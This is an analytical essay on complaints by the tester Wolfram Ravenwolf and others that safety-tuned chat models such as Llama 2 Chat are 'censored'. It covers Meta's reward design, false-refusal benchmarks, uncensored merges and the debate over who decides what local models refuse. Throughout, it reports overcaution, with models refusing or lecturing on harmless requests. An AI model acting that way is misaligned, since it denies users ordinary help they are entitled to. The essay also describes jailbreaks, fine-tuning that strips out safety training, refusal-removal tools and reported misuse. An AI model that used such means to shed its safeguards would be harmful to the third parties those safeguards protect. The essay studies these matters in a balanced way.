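# Wolfram Ravenwolf on refusals and "censored" chat models

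## Who is Wolfram Ravenwolf, and what did they object to in Llama 2 Chat?

Wolfram Ravenwolf tests language models. They became known for long comparisons, made by hand, on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run such models on their own computers. From 2023 they complained that safety tuning, the part of a chat model's training that teaches it to decline or soften answers judged harmful, made models refuse harmless requests, moralize and help less. Their main example was Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in July 2023. The forum calls models with many trained refusals "censored", a label critics dispute, and models with few of them "uncensored".

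Ravenwolf builds models as well as testing them. On Hugging Face, a site for publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, Ravenwolf gives "Local LLMs" as their interest and lists 19 uploads, 15 of them last updated in February or March 2024. These include miqu-1-120b and miquliz-120b, both merges, which Ravenwolf assembled from the layers of existing models without a full new training run. It is fairly clear that the uploads were for hobbyists. The second version of miquliz comes in six sizes of one compressed format, and the smallest stores each of some 120 billion parameters in about 2.4 bits, or roughly 36 gigabytes in total, which fits in the memory of two large gaming cards. Ravenwolf later became an AI engineer at the company ellamind, where they evaluate models.

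### From base model to chat model

A base model is trained only to continue text, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by writing more questions like it. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Meta published Llama 2 in both forms, at sizes up to 70 billion parameters. The refusals came from the chat version, and people who tried the base model that summer saw few or none.

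On release day, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert described how Meta trained the model in *Llama 2*, a post in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. Meta first trained the base model on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then fine-tuned it on 27,540 examples from paid annotators. Next, it used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and marked which was better, and by how much. Meta used these comparisons to train a reward model, a copy of the language model altered to output a single score instead of text. The chat model then wrote several answers to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta trained the chat model on the best. Meta went through five versions this way, collecting new comparisons every week. For the last version, it added PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the model in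 small steps toward higher scores.

Safety tuning runs through most of this. Annotators judged helpfulness and safety under separate guidelines, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each, hoping to avoid a trade-off between the two that Anthropic had run into earlier. But a single answer then has two scores, and the training needs one. As Lambert explained a few days later in a second Interconnects post, Meta sent an answer to the safety model if the prompt carried a safety tag, or if the safety model flagged the answer anyway. Written out for a prompt *p* and an answer *a*, the rule is:

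- reward(*a*, *p*) = safety score, if *p* has a safety tag or the safety model flags *a*
- reward(*a*, *p*) = helpfulness score, otherwise

Once the safety score applies to an answer, its helpfulness stops counting. A flat refusal and a careful, useful reply are then judged on safety alone, where the refusal is hard to beat. Lambert thought the method "clearly needs a bit of work" for answers on which the two reward models disagree strongly, such as one that scores high on helpfulness and low on safety.

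Meta also used context distillation. It had the model answer with a safety instruction in front of the prompt, then trained it to answer the same way without the instruction. This makes the caution part of the model's weights, so a user can't remove it by deleting a line of text.

Meta's paper on the release, *Llama 2* (2023), says that open base models had caught up with closed ones like GPT-3, but that none of them could replace a product such as ChatGPT. It attributes the difference to heavy tuning toward human preferences, which it credits with making the products more usable and safer. That tuning was expensive, and the companies that did it often did not explain how, which held back outside research on alignment. With Llama 2 Chat, Meta tried to do all of this tuning openly, including the safety work. In Meta's own tests, using prompts written to draw out harmful answers, the largest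 chat model gave one about 4% of the time, against about 7% for ChatGPT.

But a low number there doesn't show that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because it could also get to 4% by refusing whatever looks doubtful.

### What users ran into

Users soon began to post examples of refusals that looked doubtful. Lambert called the chat model "trigger-happy" and gave two cases that people had passed around in the first week. It would not explain how to make spicy mayo or how to kill a process, the ordinary phrase for stopping a program that has hung. Lambert also found the model "very annoying" to use, a criticism that is more telling after praising the release only days earlier than it would be from someone who disliked the project.

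Complaints continued into October, when Leqi Zhong gathered several from Reddit in the Daily Dot article *‘Llama 2 went on a rampage about political correctness’*. One user had asked for help renaming files whose names ended in "mp4" without the dot. Llama 2 reportedly replied that this was "a harmful and unethical request" and warned that renaming a file without the user's consent could damage their device or data, even though the user had made the request. Another user asked for a story with a sad ending, which Llama 2 refused to write on the grounds that it might make readers feel bad.

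Not every complaint on the list belongs there. In some of the posts Zhong describes, users complained that the model would not give the ingredients of methamphetamine or thermite. Thermite has a use in welding, so that refusal is debatable, but Meta designed the safety tuning to refuse help with methamphetamine. Whether a local model should refuse even that is a question about who gets to decide, separate from whether the model can recognize a harmless request.

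Moralizing means giving ethical advice or warnings that nobody asked for. It is a different fault from refusing, because a model can moralize while doing what the user wants, but the two often occur together. The best example in Zhong's article has both. A user asked for a song telling their girlfriend how beautiful she was, and compared it to James Blunt's "You're Beautiful". The model objected. The user explained that where they lived, women took no offence at compliments on their looks, but the model still refused. The user concluded, "It wants to be a teacher instead of a tool." The lecture seems to have bothered the user at least as much as not getting the song.

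Meta had seen this too. An appendix to *Llama 2* prints an exchange in which the user describes a character who considers pineapple on pizza an abomination, and the model scolds the user because other people might enjoy it. In another example, the user asks what "sex in a pan" tastes like. An early version of the model correctly treats it as a dessert, but a version with more safety training refuses to answer on the grounds that the question is sexual. Meta presents both examples as failures. They are stronger evidence than the screenshots because Meta had good reason to leave them out, and because the dessert example shows that the model stopped using knowledge it had.

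The remaining charge is that safety tuning makes a model less helpful even when it does answer. This is harder to show because there is no refusal to cite. The closest thing to direct evidence is again in Meta's appendix, where an answer given before context distillation contains the information the user wanted, while the answer given afterward is mostly a lecture. Meta describes the change as making the response vague. A classifier that looks for refusals, or a person skimming for the word "cannot", could easily miss a reply like that.

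However, Llama 2 Chat did well when human raters compared it with its rivals on about 4,000 prompts. It was clearly ahead of the other open models and about level with the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. In the first Interconnects post, Lambert was convinced for the first time that an open model had reached ChatGPT's level, except in coding. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that safety tuning had ruined the model across the board. But they don't settle the charge, because the raters compared Llama 2 Chat with other companies' models, not with a version of itself without safety tuning. Meta also cautioned that the limits of the prompt set could make such ratings noisy. If few of the prompts touched on subjects the model tended to refuse, raters would hardly have seen the problem.

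### Why it might have happened

Lambert mainly suspected too much RLHF. On comparisons held back from training, reward models agree with human annotators only 65 to 75% of the time, because the annotators' preferences are varied and noisy. This does little harm early in training, when the answers that score higher mostly are better. If training goes on too long, the chat model starts to learn whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not a person would like it. For example, if the safety model scores refusals slightly too high when the word "kill" appears, a short training run might make the chat model slightly too likely to refuse, while a long one could make it refuse whenever it sees the word. The score keeps rising throughout, so anyone who watches only the score will miss the problem. Lambert's own team was trying to guard against this by running separate tests of general ability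 after each pass through the training data.

Lambert also raised other possible explanations. One drew on work by Anthropic suggesting that developers should make a model helpful first and harmless second, because training both at once produces evasive answers. Lambert also wondered whether the cause was the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. This matters for local models because their users can write that prompt themselves. It also affects how far to trust the screenshots, since some of the most alarming ones came from a third-party website that hosted the model, and in at least one case people could not reproduce the result elsewhere.

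In July 2023, this was at most informed guessing. Better evidence that safety tuning was the cause comes from Meta, which trained versions of the model with different amounts of safety data and counted the refusals.

### One in two thousand, or one in four

Meta measured how often the model refused legitimate requests, which it calls false refusals, on two sets of prompts. *Llama 2* reports a rate of about 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts. On borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless, the rate rose as Meta added safety data and reached 27%, a figure Lambert followed with an exclamation mark.

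Many readers focused on the other number, a false refusal rate of one in 2,000, and some didn't believe it at all. They argued that to be wrong that rarely, a model would have to sort harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. Even people can't do that, they said, because two people would probably disagree more often than that about what counts as harmful, even after thinking it over, and language models in 2023 had worse judgment than people. They also pointed out that users had found many absurd refusals within days, and that the examples in Meta's own appendix suggested the model was reacting to single words such as "sex" or "bomb".

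All of that is good reason to doubt that Llama 2 Chat wrongly refused only one request in 2,000 in everyday use. But Meta's 0.05% figure covered only its helpfulness prompts, and it may well be right for those. If hardly any of them sound dangerous, a model can score well without being able to tell a harmless request from a harmful one. Even a model that never refused anything would score 0%. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well Llama 2 Chat could make that distinction, and it did badly on the borderline set, which tested that ability.

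The gap between Meta's number and the users' experience then comes down largely to how often a person's requests sound dangerous. Call that share *b*, and take 27% as the rate for such requests:

overall rate = 0.0005 × (1 − *b*) + 0.27 × *b*

With *b* at 1%, the model wrongly refuses about 0.3% of requests, six times the headline figure of 0.05%. The rate rises to 1.4% when *b* is 5% and 2.7% when it is 10%. Someone who sends 50 requests a day would get one false refusal every 40 days at 0.05%, but about five a week at 1.4%. A system administrator who often asks how to kill processes, or a novelist writing about a murder, could easily get that many, while someone who asks for recipes and cover letters might rarely see one. People who test models as a hobby presumably have the highest *b*, because they look for requests near the limit of what a model will answer.

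This arithmetic makes the two sides compatible, but I doubt that it explains everything.

It cannot explain the renamed files or the love song, where nothing in the request sounds dangerous. Those may have been rare accidents that spread because they were funny. People don't post screenshots of ordinary replies, and a model with so many users will produce some absurd ones even at a rate of one in 2,000. Or Meta's helpfulness prompts may have been tamer than what people type at home. We can't tell which from screenshots, because they don't show how many requests the model answered normally.

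Meta did not reply to Zhong's questions about the model's training data and security measures. Lambert had assumed from the start that a company willing to publish the 27% figure was already working on the problem. Ollama, which makes a program for running local models, later reported in *Llama 3 is not very censored* (2024) that Llama 3 gave fewer than a third as many false refusals as Llama 2.

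## How did their comparisons record refusals, and do controlled tests agree?

Ravenwolf asked every model the same questions, which gave their comparisons an advantage over users' screenshots. But their factual test didn't score refusals separately, and their clearest remarks about censorship concern creative writing, which is much harder to score.

### Eighteen questions

In the factual test, Ravenwolf fed a model information in pieces, which it had to acknowledge with "OK", and then asked 18 multiple-choice questions. In a second, blind run, they asked the questions without the information. They also noted whether the model followed format instructions, such as answering with a single letter.

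The questions probably came from training that Ravenwolf had to take at work. *LLM "serious use" comparison*, a short note on a Reddit post, describes a tester who regularly completed data protection training and used the material and its exam questions to test models. The note doesn't name the tester, but the post's writer claims to be known for comparisons "focusing on chat and roleplay", and at least one of Ravenwolf's 18 questions dealt with suspicious emails. If the post is Ravenwolf's, even the serious test involved some role-play, because the tester made the model answer as a character they had invented.

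Ravenwolf's early 2024 test of Gembo-v1-70b shows how the scoring worked. ChuckMcSneed, a Hugging Face user who ran a separate benchmark, had asked Ravenwolf to try the model after it scored unusually high there. Ravenwolf posted the result in the discussion *Performance*. Gembo got 18 out of 18 with the information and 16 out of 18 without it. It acknowledged every piece of input with "OK" but did not follow the instructions on answer length. Its two mistakes without the information were on the hardest question in the series and on one about suspicious emails, which Ravenwolf called a lapse of common sense. Gembo shared sixth place in the ranking, behind GPT-4 Turbo and just ahead of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct.

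None of these entries counts refusals. If Gembo had declined to discuss suspicious emails, it would have lost one point, the same as it did for giving bad advice about them. If it had replied to the training material with a lecture on privacy instead of "OK", that would have been recorded as a failure to follow instructions. Ravenwolf commented on individual mistakes and could have mentioned a refusal there, but the score alone doesn't show whether a model lost points by refusing or by making other mistakes.

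Eighteen questions are also too few to reliably detect rare refusals. A model that refuses 15% of such questions would still answer all 18 about one time in twenty (0.85^18 ≈ 0.05), so a run without refusals is weak evidence that a model rarely refuses. The small sample also makes the ranking imprecise. If the questions are a sample of what a user might ask, a score of 16 out of 18 is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 67% to 97%, and a one-question gap between neighboring models means almost nothing.

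Ravenwolf ran Gembo compressed to about five bits per parameter, using the Alpaca prompt format, one of several conventions for marking where the user's words end and the model's begin. They knew the format could matter, since their model card for *miqu-1-120b* links to a comparison in which they ran Mixtral 8x7B Instruct with 17 different templates. Compression can greatly reduce accuracy. *mmlu pro combined results model quantization comparison*, a set of tables on dev.to, shows Llama 3 70B answering 54% of 789 business questions correctly at about four bits per parameter, but only 32% at about two. Most of the damage seems to come from extreme compression, since the smaller Llama 3 8B scored 19% at four bits and 20% at eight. Five bits was therefore probably fine for Gembo. But these scores only measure correct answers, and compressing a model to fit a gaming card may also change how often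 it refuses.

### Miqu, Miquliz and the cost of censorship

Ravenwolf posted the Gembo result in a discussion that had started with Miqu 120B, their merge of a leaked Mistral AI model with itself. By then, ChuckMcSneed had run more than 80 models through a benchmark that included tests of poems and stylized writing. Miqu 120B was the second model, after ChatGPT, to pass the stylized writing test completely. But ChuckMcSneed said it couldn't reliably write good poems, repeated itself, and suffered from censorship.

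Ravenwolf asked ChuckMcSneed to try Miquliz 120B, a new merge of Miqu with another model, lzlv. ChuckMcSneed reported that lzlv had "decensored it quite a lot". They had needed jailbreaks, prompts worded to get a model past its refusals, with the Miqu models, but said Miquliz "just worked".

Ravenwolf then asked whether ChuckMcSneed agreed that Miqu 120B would be ideal for tasks that need precision, where censorship doesn't matter, and Miquliz for creative work, where censorship would be "a detriment". ChuckMcSneed supported only the creative use, saying Miquliz was less likely to avoid aggression and a bit less prone to moralizing and "toxic optimism", which was good for role-play. They had barely used it for anything else.

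This exchange included no test of the other half, that censorship doesn't matter for precise work, and there is some reason to doubt it. Dave Aitel's *LLMs and refusals* (2024), a post to a security mailing list, discusses using local models to turn unstructured text into database records. This is precise work, but the text may well describe crimes or attacks, and if the model refuses to process a document, the database will be missing that document's records.

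ChuckMcSneed's results also complicate the creative half, because in two comparisons the model that refused less was not the better stylist. Miqu 120B needed jailbreaks and then got full marks for stylized writing, while Miquliz needed none and lost three quarters of a point, partly for being verbose. In a second discussion, *Your benchs on 2 more models?*, ChuckMcSneed compared two other variants of Miqu. Senku was less censored and needed less jailbreaking, but it had become drier and more formal, and its stylized-writing score fell significantly. The more censored variant did somewhat better than the original at poems.

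That is only four models and one judge, and the models differ in more than their refusals. The jailbreaks still make the comparison more useful than it looks, because they let ChuckMcSneed score how well a model could write separately from the effort of getting past its refusals. A user who doesn't know how to get past them, or doesn't want to bother, has to deal with them on every request and may never see the good writing.

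A model can also spoil a response without refusing the request. In a review that Ravenwolf reprinted on the model card, a Reddit user loved Miqu 120B but couldn't get it to play a sarcastic assistant. It would mock a spelling mistake, then add that "sometimes misspellings happen", even after the user had told it several times not to apologize.

ChuckMcSneed compared their own scores with Ravenwolf's for the models both had tested and found no correlation, although both testers agreed that two favorites, Goliath and lzlv, were good. This doesn't discredit either benchmark, because they measured different things, but it means that a high place in Ravenwolf's factual ranking did not predict how well a model would write.

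More raters help less than one might hope. *RP-Bench*, a role-play benchmark, collected 1,857 votes from people choosing between two replies, and its top models are still statistically tied. It rates models on the Elo scale, as in chess, and one typical model has a 95% interval from 1405 to 1662. Across that range, the model's expected win rate against an opponent rated 1500 runs from 37% to 72%. Language models are unreliable judges too. When they saw the same 168 pairs with the order swapped, 64% of their verdicts flipped.

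### Prompts that only sound dangerous

Refusals are easier to measure than style if the prompts suit the purpose. *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, uses 250 safe prompts of ten types, all of which resemble unsafe ones. One type uses words with two meanings, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. Others use figures of speech, or ask about historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The test also includes 200 unsafe prompts to catch models that never refuse. People classified the replies as compliance, full refusal or partial refusal.

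With Meta's original system prompt, the largest Llama 2 Chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 16%. This partly supports Lambert's suspicion of the system prompt, since removing it halved the combined refusal rate from 60% to about 30%. The remaining rate is close to Meta's 27% on its own borderline set.

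The controlled test supports the users' claim that Llama 2 Chat often treated harmless requests as harmful. It can't show how often this happened in ordinary use, because Röttger and colleagues chose prompts that were likely to mislead models.

Sorting 450 replies by hand is feasible, but for larger sets researchers often count replies that open with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". *Base LLMs refuse too* used this method on 100 harmful instructions and warned that it probably missed some refusals. It still found a surprising number of refusals in base models from three families, including the first LLaMA, so some of a chat model's refusals may not come from its safety tuning. But those requests were harmful, and a base model that refuses some of them may still answer a harmless question about a Python process.

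*OR-Bench* (2024), by Cui, Chiang, Stoica and colleagues, took the XSTest idea much further, with 80,000 harmless prompts that sounded risky. They used a language model to create these by rewriting harmful requests, and tested 32 models from eight families. Models that refused more of the truly toxic requests mostly refused more of the harmless ones too. A low refusal rate may therefore come from better judgment or from less caution, and ranking models by how little they refuse can't distinguish the two without results on toxic prompts.

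### Llama 3 and later models

In the model card for Llama 3, released in April 2024, Meta wrote that it had changed its fine-tuning in response to developers' feedback about refusals. It said the new model was significantly less likely than Llama 2 to refuse falsely, but gave no rate. Ollama did not say which prompts its figure of under a third covers. One of the two sources it lists is *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests. If the figure came from those tests, it may not apply to requests for love songs or murder mysteries.

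Ollama also published the answers that a small Llama 2 model and a small Llama 3 model gave to three prompts. When asked for help to "kill time at the airport", Llama 2 replied that it could not encourage illegal or unethical activities, while Llama 3 suggested looking around the shops and restaurants. When asked how destructive a bomb made from all the world's uranium would be, Llama 2 called the question inappropriate, and Llama 3 began an estimate.

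The most interesting of the three examples is a request for code that formats the user's hard drive, because running it really would destroy data. Llama 2 refused and told the user that tampering with someone else's computer is illegal, although the user had said it was their own. Llama 3 wrote the code and warned the user to make a backup first. The user hadn't asked for either warning, but a competent colleague would have given Llama 3's. Three chosen examples can't establish a refusal rate, but they do suggest that Llama 3 interpreted requests more accurately than Llama 2, which is a better way to lower the rate than refusing less across the board.

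By 2026 some testers had begun to record refusals in a way that Ravenwolf's factual test did not. *NSFW Model Testing Details*, from Novelcrafter, a company that makes software for novelists, rates models on creative writing at mild, moderate and high intensity, and one of its four ratings is "Moderated/Refusal". In June 2026 the company found that Mistral Medium 3.1 resisted writing bigotry or insults but wrote violence without objecting, and would write sexual scenes if the user gave it more detailed instructions. A single refusal rate would hide why a thriller writer would call this model uncensored while someone writing a racist villain might well call it censored.

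Politics is another such subject. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested models from five companies, including Meta, and found them significantly less likely to criticize governments that restrict free expression. An average over many harmless topics could easily hide this difference too.

### Does safety tuning make a model less able?

Llama 2 Chat could have refused too often without being any less capable when it did answer. Finding out whether safety tuning also reduces ability requires training the same model with different amounts of safety tuning, then measuring both refusals and ability.

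In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun, Attanasio and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models on ordinary instructions mixed with varying numbers of safety examples. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made the models much safer without making them significantly less capable on standard benchmarks. With too many, the models began to refuse safe prompts that looked like unsafe ones. Over-refusal can therefore appear without a general loss of ability.

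Meta's experiment with Llama 2 supports the same conclusion. The average helpfulness score stayed level while false refusals rose, though the score came from Meta's own reward model, which makes it weaker evidence than an outside test. Research on removing refusals is also consistent with this conclusion. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* reports largely eliminating the model's refusals while keeping its general capabilities.

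Ravenwolf's own later tests measure ability more reliably than the 18 questions did. By December 2024 Ravenwolf had switched to the 410-question computer science section of MMLU-Pro, a public benchmark with up to ten options per question, and ran some models through it several times. The repeat runs were useful in *LLM Comparison/Test*, a report from January 2025, where a third run moved the model Athene-V2-Chat down the ranking because its scores fluctuated. However, few computer science exam questions sound dangerous, and a refusal would again count only as a missing answer. The benchmark can therefore show whether a heavily tuned chat model still knows its computer science, but it is close to useless for telling whether the model would help with a murder mystery.

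The business section of the same benchmark offers a rough comparison between a "censored" and an "uncensored" model. Dolphin is a version of Mixtral whose maker filtered refusals out of the training data. In the dev.to tables, it answered 44% of the business questions correctly, against 39% for Mistral's own chat version. This gap is weak evidence that removing refusals helps, because the two models had different training data throughout. Tuning changes that have little to do with refusals can also move scores much further. One variant of Llama 3 8B scored 42% on the same questions, twice the standard version's score.

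Multiple-choice questions also can't measure what worried Ravenwolf about creative work. Neurohive's *Which AI Can Play a Villain* describes a study that comes closer, in which researchers had 17 models play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels from hero to villain. Each model got a scene, a list of personality traits such as "loyal" or "manipulative", and an instruction to stay strictly in character. Another language model then judged how faithful the performance was.

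*Too Good to Be Bad* (2025) reports that models' average scores for playing characters fell from about 3.2 out of 5 for the most virtuous to about 2.6 for the villains. The models had particular trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and tended to replace scheming with plain aggression. A model's general standing as a chatbot did not reliably predict how well it played villains, and some of the most heavily safety-tuned models did especially badly.

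This is the best support so far for Ravenwolf's view that censorship harms creative work, and it concerns replies in which the models did play the part. But the researchers compared finished models from different companies, which differ in much besides safety tuning, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of that tuning. Stories also usually have more heroes than villains, as Neurohive points out, so part of the gap may come from the models having had less villainous dialogue to learn from.

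## Who should decide what a local model refuses?

Ravenwolf's writing suggests that the person who runs a model should decide how often it refuses. The argument below combines remarks from three places, and Ravenwolf doesn't draw this conclusion in any of them.

1. Refusals matter more in some tasks than in others. Ravenwolf called censorship "a detriment" in creative work and suggested that it doesn't matter in tasks that need precision.
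2. Users should pick a model that suits their own tasks. Ravenwolf's *The Great LLM Showdown*, written in the voice of Amy, an AI assistant they created, describes their search for the "best all-rounder LLM" for their own use.
3. Nobody else can rightfully restrict what users do with a model they have. On the card for *miqu-1-120b*, Ravenwolf wrote that there is no copyright owner who could "restrict usage, once you have acquired the files".
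4. So the user should decide what the model refuses.

The weakest step is about copyright. Ravenwolf lists it under "What I know", on the grounds that a machine produced the weights, but courts had not settled the question in early 2024. Developers can also limit use by making people accept conditions before they download a model, and laws against fraud or threats apply regardless of the license. Even if Mistral can't stop people from using Miqu, it doesn't follow that they may use it however they like, let alone that Mistral should have trained it to refuse less.

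### Everyone's data

The same card has a short statement on ethics, which is about public access to generative AI rather than refusals. Ravenwolf writes that generative AI exists only because developers trained it mostly on human data, much of it copyrighted and probably taken without express consent. Synthetic data, which other models produce, ultimately derives from human data too. Ravenwolf thinks it "only fair" that the public, as the real creators of the content, should have free access to the result.

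This issue arose with Miqu because its weights had leaked. Ravenwolf joked on the card that nobody should use the model for this reason, then gave the reasons above for sharing it. But the argument is about who may have a model. It supports control over the model's behavior only if anyone entitled to have a model is also entitled to change what it refuses, a premise Ravenwolf doesn't state on the card.

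One could defend that premise by saying that a refusal withholds knowledge the public supplied, so a model that won't discuss a subject is only partly accessible. But if the claim to access comes from everyone's contribution, then everyone has it, including people a user might harm. Shared property usually comes with shared rules, so the argument could support public regulation as easily as private choice. Ravenwolf's position is stronger because each user has a separate copy, and changing one doesn't affect the others. That is a good reason to let someone use a modified model to write a murder mystery, but a poor reason to let someone use it to plan scam calls, which would harm other people.

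### Hartford's four reasons

Eric Hartford's *Uncensored Models* makes the case for user control much more fully. Hartford, the engineer behind the Dolphin models, published the essay in May 2023, two months before Llama 2 came out. Ollama's *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally* (2023) recommended the essay on August 1, along with several uncensored models that people could already run instead of Meta's chat version.

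Hartford gives four reasons. First, the chat models of the time were mostly trained on ChatGPT's answers, and Hartford thinks they absorbed American popular culture and a progressive political bias as a result. Hartford argues that Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans all deserve their own models. Second, refusals interfere with legitimate uses, such as writing novels with evil characters, erotic role-play, and asking how a bomb works out of curiosity, which Hartford considers very different from building one. Third, Hartford believes owners should control their models as they control their toasters, cars, lighters and knives: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Fourth, people who want to give a model their own values need to start from one without somebody else's, which Hartford calls "composable alignment".

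Journalists tended to quote Hartford's ownership argument, but its examples support his case less than he wants. A car goes where its driver wants, but the driver needs a license and has to obey speed limits, because other people use the road. Owning a toaster gives you the right to modify it, but doesn't oblige the manufacturer to build one without a thermostat. The argument is therefore a better defense of altering Llama 2 Chat than a criticism of Meta for releasing it as it was.

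The cultural argument fits the complaints about Llama 2 Chat better, especially the one about the love song, in which the model ignored local manners. But a reader of the essay asked how Hartford could tell which answers were biased, and whether correcting them would only introduce his own bias. The question is fair, because an uncensored model also reflects someone's choices about what to leave out.

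Hartford calls it "unarguably a good thing" for a popular public chatbot to resist dangerous questions, and notes that alignment protects the company behind it legally and politically. A business that offers a model to customers has good reason to want some refusals, and Hartford's argument allows for them.

Commenters under Hartford's release of an uncensored WizardLM model conceded much less. The thread, *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL*, opens with a threat to call the "internet police" over thought crimes, which is almost certainly a joke. Another user played along, accusing the model of scratching their car and stealing their apples. The serious replies mostly celebrated the freedom to choose one's own values. Nobody seriously defended safety tuning, though critics of uncensored models probably wouldn't comment there. One user complained that the model still refused some requests until they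 reassured it.

### What people on r/LocalLLaMA wanted

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA more systematically than a few essays and threads allow. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025 and sorted them into topics by computer. From the most-commented posts in the relevant topics, they analyzed 134 posts and 2,270 comments for recurring themes. One motive they found for using open models was getting around "prescriptive censorship".

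Members criticized the "paternalistic" filters of proprietary models, and one said a model limited for safety was like "a dull knife that can't cut". They wanted to set their own safety standards, and used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things. Some defended the erotic role-play as a safer alternative to conventional pornography. Their view is close to Ravenwolf's on creative work, but they were complaining about proprietary models. Ravenwolf's main example, Llama 2 Chat, was open-weight, so switching to an open model was not enough to escape the problem.

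Avoiding censorship was only one reason members ran models at home. They also wanted a model that stayed the same, because companies changed theirs without notice and broke people's work. They wanted privacy for their own code or, for one member, for patients in therapy. They could also experiment without worrying about usage fees. One member had processed 8 billion tokens for $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider.

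There were also good reasons not to run a model locally. Members found the software hard to install and said that open models generally lagged behind closed ones, particularly in languages other than English. Running a model locally didn't reliably save money either. One member estimated that Apple's M4 hardware would have to run constantly at full capacity for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices. Someone who put up with this to avoid refusals presumably cared a good deal about them, but many members may have come for privacy or the price and hardly thought about refusals.

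The study is good evidence that some members wanted to escape censorship, but it can't show how many did. Lee and colleagues report themes without counting how many members held each view, and they deliberately chose busy threads. Their sampled posts had about 119 comments each, against roughly 14 in the full collection. (That average covers 124 posts, ten fewer than they say they analyzed.) People argue about censorship, so a sample of busy threads may well exaggerate how much members cared about it. Users content with a model's refusals had little reason to post, and those content with ChatGPT might never have joined the forum.

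### Harm to other people

User control is easiest to defend when only the user has anything at stake, but even then the defense assumes an adult who knows what they want. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*, about a venture capital firm's support for uncensored models, warned in its headline that the AI would tell users how to kill themselves. Owning the computer is a weak argument for user control if the user is in crisis or is a child.

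Harm to others is the larger objection, and it has become more pressing since 2023. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by NPR's Huo Jingnan, covers open-weight models that people have altered to never refuse. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Altering a model this way used to require expertise, but now requires very little.

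The evidence of misuse is still anecdotal. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, a user wanted to get around a model's refusals to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool for removing refusals. Neither case shows that a model gave useful help. But developers can't see what people ask a model on their own computers, so the lack of better evidence is not very reassuring and gives little support to the members of r/LocalLLaMA who, according to Lee and colleagues, saw little risk of misuse.

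Those members argued that there will always be bad actors, with or without open models. The same is true of any dangerous product. What matters is how many more people succeed in doing harm with open models, or how much more harm they do. A better reply is that the information is available elsewhere, since refusing to explain something protects nobody if a library book explains it just as well. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told NPR that a model is an information system like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool.

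But a model can do more than supply information. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research center, worries more about encouragement. He has watched altered models respond to a bomb plot with "Oh, what a great idea". A search engine won't say that to a lonely and angry person, and a library book won't write a thousand scam messages. The argument that the material is already available elsewhere works well for facts that are easy to find, but much less well for company, praise or labor.

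Hartford argues that users are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they are with a knife. That seems right for most people who ask how a bomb works, since very few of them will ever build one. Legal responsibility works best when the police can find the offender and the damage is small enough to repair. It does less to protect people from a scammer in another country, and it comes too late for the victims of a bombing.

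A developer also can't take back a model it has released. A critic of Llama 2's release complained in *Llama We Doing This Again?* that the model "cannot be unreleased or fully patched". If ChatGPT turns out to help with something dangerous, OpenAI can change it for everyone at once. Meta can publish a better Llama, but the old copies will still work. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA saw this permanence as an advantage, because it would make laws against AI pointless to enforce. They also predicted that driving models off trusted sites would create a black market of less secure downloads.

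A local model can't be recalled after release, which makes mistakes more serious but also weakens the case for heavy safety tuning. Someone determined to misuse a model can download an altered one, while an ordinary novelist still faces the refusals. Refusals may still stop people who act on impulse, but they will stop fewer as altered models become easier to find.

For the worst harms, developers therefore have to act before release. WYSU describes early research in which filtering material about biological weapons out of the training data made models less likely to give harmful information. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, also recommends that developers test a model's potential for harm before releasing it. These measures take some of the choice away from users, who can't retrieve knowledge a model never learned. They also have drawbacks, because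 knowledge that could help an attacker may be useful in medicine.

Weidmann's deeper objection is that so few companies make these decisions. Weidmann argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that will "lock in power structures forever". Reboot's *AI Alignment Is Censorship* similarly calls "alignment" branding that hides the power companies and states have over what models do. This concern is a good reason to watch developers closely, but a weaker reason to remove refusals at home, because doing so doesn't change the version everyone else uses.

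### Who sets the default?

Most people will probably never alter a model, so they get whatever the developer ships. That makes the developer partly responsible for both harmful answers and absurd refusals. Meta could have addressed more of the users' complaints without giving up refusals altogether, as it later showed with Llama 3.

A default can also be adjustable. Meta released the Llama 2 base model alongside the chat version, and some users praised Meta for leaving the choice to them. But tuning a base model takes skill and computing power, while a system prompt is far easier to change. Meta could have put more of the chat model's caution in the system prompt instead of training it into the model through context distillation.

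A scammer can edit a system prompt as easily as a novelist can, so adjustable defaults suit requests where a wrong answer does little damage, such as insults, love songs and villains' speeches. Most of the complaints about Llama 2 Chat were about such requests, and it is hard to see why Meta should have the final say on them. A setting that anyone can change does not resolve the much harder question of how to handle a request for help with a weapon.

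### Fewer refusals or none

People who complained about censorship did not all want the same thing. Dwayne Charrington, a developer whose blog post Zhong quoted, wanted a model that "doesn't assume the user is trying to commit a crime", not one that helped terrorists make bombs. He was asking for fewer false refusals, which better training could provide. Similarly, some members of r/LocalLLaMA asked Google to relax overly strict filters in a future version of Gemma.

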